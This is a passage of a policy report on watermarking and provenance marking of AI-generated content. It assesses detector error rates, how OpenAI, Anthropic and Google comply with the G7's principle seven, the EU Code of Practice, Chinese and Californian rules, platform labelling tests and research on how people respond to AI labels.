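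The table keeps the detection rate at 95% for simplicity, but in practice a stricter threshold misses more marks. For text, longer passages can offset this. In the simplified watermark from the previous section, marked words score 0.6 on average instead of 0.5. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would find half of all marked passages at a length of about 135 words. To find the same share, it would need about 240 words at a rate of 0.1% and about 565 at one in a million.

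Gesny and Giboulot argue that in realistic use, robustness and security matter more than an extremely low false alarm rate. This is fair for a newspaper checking a single picture but less persuasive for platforms, especially since Gowal and colleagues expect detectors eventually to check most content shared on the web.

The same calculation applies to classifiers, which look for typical features of AI output and need no mark, but their error rates are higher. OpenAI reported in 2024 that an early classifier recognised about 98% of images from its DALL·E 3 model and wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of images that were not AI-generated. The classifier also attributed 5–10% of images from other companies' models to DALL·E 3. Principle seven calls for an identifier of the service or model, so a tool that misattributes images this often is a poor substitute for a mark.

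### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Failure to detect a mark does not show that a person made the content. The mark may have been too weak to detect, as in about one in five of OpenAI's 200-token psychology passages, or editing may have removed it. The developer may also never have added one. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* notes that text from older Claude models may have no mark, and ChatGPT's text has none by default outside the EU. OpenAI's public checker therefore gives no firm result when it finds no mark.

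Open-weight models leave the largest gap in marking. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run the models on their own computer. Watermarks such as SynthID are added by software that runs alongside the model, and people who run the model themselves can leave that software out. Signed records have the same weakness, because the user decides whether to sign the output.

A developer of an open-weight model can still mark everything that its own website and API produce. It can also include watermarking in the software it publishes with the model, but it cannot make other people use that software. Under principle seven's feasibility clause, this justifies unmarked output from downloaded copies, but not from the developer's own service.

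Young and colleagues worry that, as provenance data become common, viewers will distrust genuine content that lacks them, such as footage of human rights abuses that bystanders film with whatever device they have.

### OpenAI's objections to text watermarks

OpenAI had a working text watermark but decided not to use it, for reasons it gave in an August 2024 update. The company put sound and images first because it considered them riskier. It described the text watermark as highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing, but said it was "trivial" for bad actors to get around by translating the text or rewording it with another model. Even a low false positive rate would produce many false positives across so much text. OpenAI also feared that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, especially non-native English speakers. It was looking into signed metadata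 for text instead, because a signature produces no false positives.

Commercial worries also influenced OpenAI. In an OpenAI survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. Aaronson, who developed his watermark while working at OpenAI, recalls that its leaders worried mostly about losing customers to a competitor that didn't use one. A company that adds a watermark alone runs that risk, but the risk shrinks when a law covers all its competitors.

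OpenAI has since begun to watermark images, audio and, in the EU, ChatGPT's text. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, it still calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations", and its own editing test supports this. For now, only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the text detector. Rijo reports that this is because it may miss watermarks or produce false positives.

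The concern about non-native speakers also remains. Xiang Li, the first author of the textGrain paper, told 樊 that the watermark cannot show how much of a text AI wrote and how much a person did. A student who wrote an essay and asked ChatGPT to correct the English could therefore get the same positive result as one who had ChatGPT write the whole essay.

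## How to tell whether a developer has met the principle

Anyone with an account can do most of the checking. A tester generates an image, a sound clip and several hundred words of prose, both in the developer's app and through its API, because a mark may be on by default in only one of them. The tester then looks for a mark that identifies the service or model, a tool that detects the mark, and a notice telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. If any of these is missing, the developer should have explained why.

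### Do outputs identify the service or model?

OpenAI's images pass easily because their Content Credentials identify both the company and the model. Its audio has only a watermark, but OpenAI's checker identifies the watermark as OpenAI's. The checker has to report whose watermark it is because several companies now share Google's SynthID, so detecting SynthID alone would not identify the company. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners.

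Text is OpenAI's weak point. Its text watermark is off by default outside the EU, and inside the EU it covers only "eligible" text from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Rijo notes that OpenAI gives no criteria for eligibility and doesn't name the API models that support the watermark. A tester in Paris who gets an unmarked answer therefore can't tell whether the watermark failed or never applied. OpenAI says the regional launch gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Since a watermark that works in France would also work in Canada, OpenAI can't plausibly call marking infeasible outside the EU. It has to argue that marking there is not yet "appropriate", the principle's other exception, which is a fair argument for a few months but not for several years.

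Anthropic's text watermark and Content Credentials both identify Claude as the service, which is enough under the principle.

Google has marked the widest range of content. It already watermarks most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. The maxrave.dev blog post *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool* repeats Google's figure of more than 100 billion marked images and videos. Google's watermarking does not cover every product, so a tester still has to try each one.

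### Can users test content themselves?

All three companies let the public check files, but none lets the public check text.

| Developer | Open to anyone | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Free checker for Content Credentials in files | Text detector, in private preview |
| OpenAI | Website and API for images and audio | Text detector, for approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Check in the Gemini app for images, video and audio | Detector for Gemini's text |

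Anthropic accepts applications from regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU. It also admits some businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with the law. OpenAI decides case by case. Its text detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user or the conversation.

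The information on Google comes from Vappingo, an editing company. Vappingo also explains that the open-source release of SynthID-Text doesn't help outsiders much, because they can use it to watermark and check their own text but would need Google's private configuration to check Gemini's.

A journalist can check a suspicious picture with each company's tool, one at a time. OpenAI said in May 2026 that it hoped to support checks across companies in the following months. A parent who wonders whether a chatbot wrote a letter from school has no such tool.

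All three companies satisfy the principle's wording here because each has built a tool. The principle's purpose is harder to satisfy while the public can't use the text detectors, but text detection is unreliable, which is a good reason to restrict access. An assessor should accept this restriction for now, provided the developer publishes who may apply and widens access as the detector improves. The same reason would not justify restricting checks of signed metadata, which anyone can do without a similar risk.

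### Do people know they are dealing with an AI system?

Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini know they are using AI. Products that other companies build on the same models are harder cases, such as a shop's customer service chat or a voice agent that answers a clinic's telephone. People who use these may never learn which model is involved, or even that they are dealing with AI.

In these cases the developer depends on its customers. Anthropic tells businesses that build on Claude to assess for themselves what EU transparency law requires of their products. OpenAI's guidance page *EU AI Act* likewise leaves customers responsible for their own compliance. EU law partly fills this gap. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, people must be informed when they interact with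 a system such as a chatbot. Outside the EU, a developer that takes the principle seriously could make such a notice a condition of using its API. An assessor should therefore check the developer's terms for business customers as well as its own app.

OpenAI adds a visible label to a generated picture if the user's prompt requests one. This helps honest users, but somebody who wants to deceive people will not ask for a label.

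### What developers report to the OECD

A test can show that a mark is missing but not why. Developers can explain the reason through the OECD's reporting framework, which has 39 questions. Its section on provenance covers how organisations inform users about AI-generated content. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported in the first round, according to the OECD.

The OECD analysed 20 reports in September 2025. Its *G7 AI transparency reporting* says that most organisations disclosed their use of AI through user policies and interface design. Some larger firms were piloting watermarks, cryptographic signatures and Content Credentials, but adoption remained limited. Few organisations were therefore using the authentication and provenance mechanisms that principle seven's heading calls for, though most were making the disclosures that the principle only encourages.

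This finding needs careful reading, because many of the organisations had little to mark. The group included telecoms operators, consultancies and IT service firms as well as model developers. The finding also dates from September 2025, before either Anthropic or OpenAI had introduced its text watermark and almost a year before the EU's marking duty began to apply.

Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports for Brookings and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations seldom separated measures already in use from pilots and plans, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can change after submitting its report. The answers lacked detail partly because organisations could respond to many questions by confirming that they did something, without explaining how. Bogen and colleagues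 recommend more quantitative measures and a clear statement of which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined.

A useful answer about provenance would fit on one page. It would state which products mark which kinds of content, how often the detector finds the mark and how often it raises a false alarm, both measured on a described test, and who may use the detector.

Published counts of the reports differ:

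| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 19 | Reports the OECD published at the beginning of May 2025 |
| 20 | Reports in the OECD's analysis of September 2025 |
| 24 | Reports submitted by late November 2025, which Bogen and colleagues reviewed |
| 25 | The OECD's later total for the first round |

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a figure of 25 and adds that the 2025 analysis covered all of them. The second claim appears to be a mistake, because the analysis drew on 20.

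The same page introduces version 2.0 of the framework, which the OECD designed to attract a wider range of organisations, including those that deploy or provide AI systems without developing them. Organisations can submit reports at any time, and the next review will use those received by 1 September 2026. Those reports will predate both OpenAI's announcement of its text watermark on 5 October and the EU's December marking deadline for older systems.

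The review is also unlikely to rank developers. Participants in the first round strongly opposed rankings, which they thought would punish honest reporting and discourage others from taking part. A company that admits a detection rate of 17% does look worse than one that gives no figure. But without comparable figures, readers can't tell which developers follow the principle well.

### The binding version in the EU

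Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The G7 principle has a similar feasibility clause, but in the EU a public authority can reject a provider's claim that compliance wasn't feasible.

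The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a late amendment that gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As of 5 December, authorities have had only three days to act against the older systems, so an absence of fines would be little evidence of whether developers have complied.

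Six independent experts wrote the EU Code of Practice, which explains how to fulfil the duty. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own measures are adequate, which the authorities assess case by case. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that following the Code does not guarantee compliance.

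#### Marks and identifiers

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "will" for measures that signatories must take and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. For images, audio, video and text in a file format that holds metadata, signatories must apply at least signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata must include a time stamp if the time is available to the system. The Code does not name a format, but IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the requirements.

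Loose text needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither layer. Fingerprinting and logs of past output can supplement these layers but not replace them. A provider may use a single technique if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well as the combination.

Anthropic has signed the Code, but its public description of Claude's marks does not mention a watermark in the pixels of an image. Anthropic may have an argument for why its images need only one layer, but the description does not include one, so an assessor should ask for it.

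The Code is weaker than principle seven on identifiers. It only encourages signatories to record the names of the system and the provider, with the model's name as a further option (Bontcheva et al.). A developer could therefore comply with the Code and still omit the identifier that the G7 requests. In practice the gap is small, because each signatory must also offer a detector that people can use to check whether content came from its system.

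Signatories must also preserve other companies' marks. When a user uploads a picture with metadata the system recognises, the provider must keep that metadata as far as technically feasible. Its terms must forbid customers to remove or tamper with metadata marks, although open-source developers need only say in their documentation that leaving the marks intact is good practice. Principle seven contains no similar requirements.

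#### Detectors

The Code is much stricter than the G7 about detection tools. Signatories must provide a free detector for every type of mark they use, and it must be open to the general public if the public may come across the content. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests when the service is expensive to run. It may never charge regulators, journalists, researchers or civil society groups.

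The main exception is loose text. Because text watermarks are less reliable, the Code lets signatories limit the detector to verified experts until better methods become established. Anthropic and OpenAI are both using this exception, and the groups that Anthropic admits to its preview closely match the Code's list of experts.

Several smaller rules would also make good tests under principle seven:

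- The detector must show whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique, where technically feasible.
- Users must be able to download a signed result with a hash of the content and a time stamp, so a newspaper can prove later what it checked.
- The provider must delete uploaded content immediately after the check.
- A replacement detector must still recognise older marks. Without this rule, a company could make years of its own output untraceable by changing its software.

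Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation in unmarked content, is optional. Bontcheva and colleagues judged it too immature to meet the legal standard.

Marks and detectors still have no recognised benchmarks. Until they do, signatories may rely on their own documented tests. The OECD reports have the same weakness, but here a market surveillance authority can review the signatories' evidence.

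#### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section on labels for deployers, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the providers. Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. Their absence does not mean that they refused to sign or that they leave their output unmarked. Apple, for instance, is one of Google's SynthID partners.

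Google signed with reservations. Massin warned that too many overlapping labels and legal notices would make it harder for people to understand what they see. This is a reasonable objection to badly designed visible labels, but a weak one to machine-readable marks, which people see only when they or their software check for them.

### China and California

China's labelling rules, which have applied since 1 September 2025, require providers to add a visible or audible notice where content could mislead the public, and to record their name or code in the file's metadata. The authorities encourage watermarks but do not require them. Online platforms must also look for the metadata and label the posts in which they find it.

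California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, and applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. An October 2025 amendment delayed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the date the EU's duty began.

| | Principle seven | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text | Yes, though not by name | Yes | Yes | No |
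| Identifier | Service or model | Optional under the Code | Provider | Provider, system and version |
| Public checker | Developers should try | Required under the Code, with an exception for text | Not required of providers | Required, free of charge |

California comes closest to turning the G7's request for an identifier into law. A developer that records the provider, system and version in its images, and lets anyone use its checker, will satisfy most of these rules. For text, the relevant rules are China's and the EU's.

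### Do marks reach the people who see the content?

A developer can pass every check above while the public sees none of its marks, because most people come across AI-generated content on platforms that the developer doesn't control. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator at the time, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look. The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that it had posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

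Both tests took place before the EU's marking duty began and before OpenAI added SynthID to its images, so platforms now have more marks to read, but they can choose whether to read them. The EU Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata, and California's rules for large platforms begin in January 2027. Slaughter and May also say it is unsettled who is liable when somebody strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it. It could be the provider, the platform or the person who posted it.

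None of this puts a developer in breach of principle seven, which concerns the developer's own systems. But a developer that also runs a platform, as Google does with YouTube, can't use that as an excuse if its platform fails to show the developer's own marks.

Labels that do reach people have mixed effects. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. People evidently took the label partly as a warning about accuracy, although it only describes how the headline was produced.

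Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The argument moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect, although almost everyone who saw one believed it.

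The two results are compatible because readers can weigh the reasons in an argument but have little to judge a headline by except its source. A label can therefore meet principle seven's aim of helping people recognise AI-generated content and still do little to protect them from persuasion.
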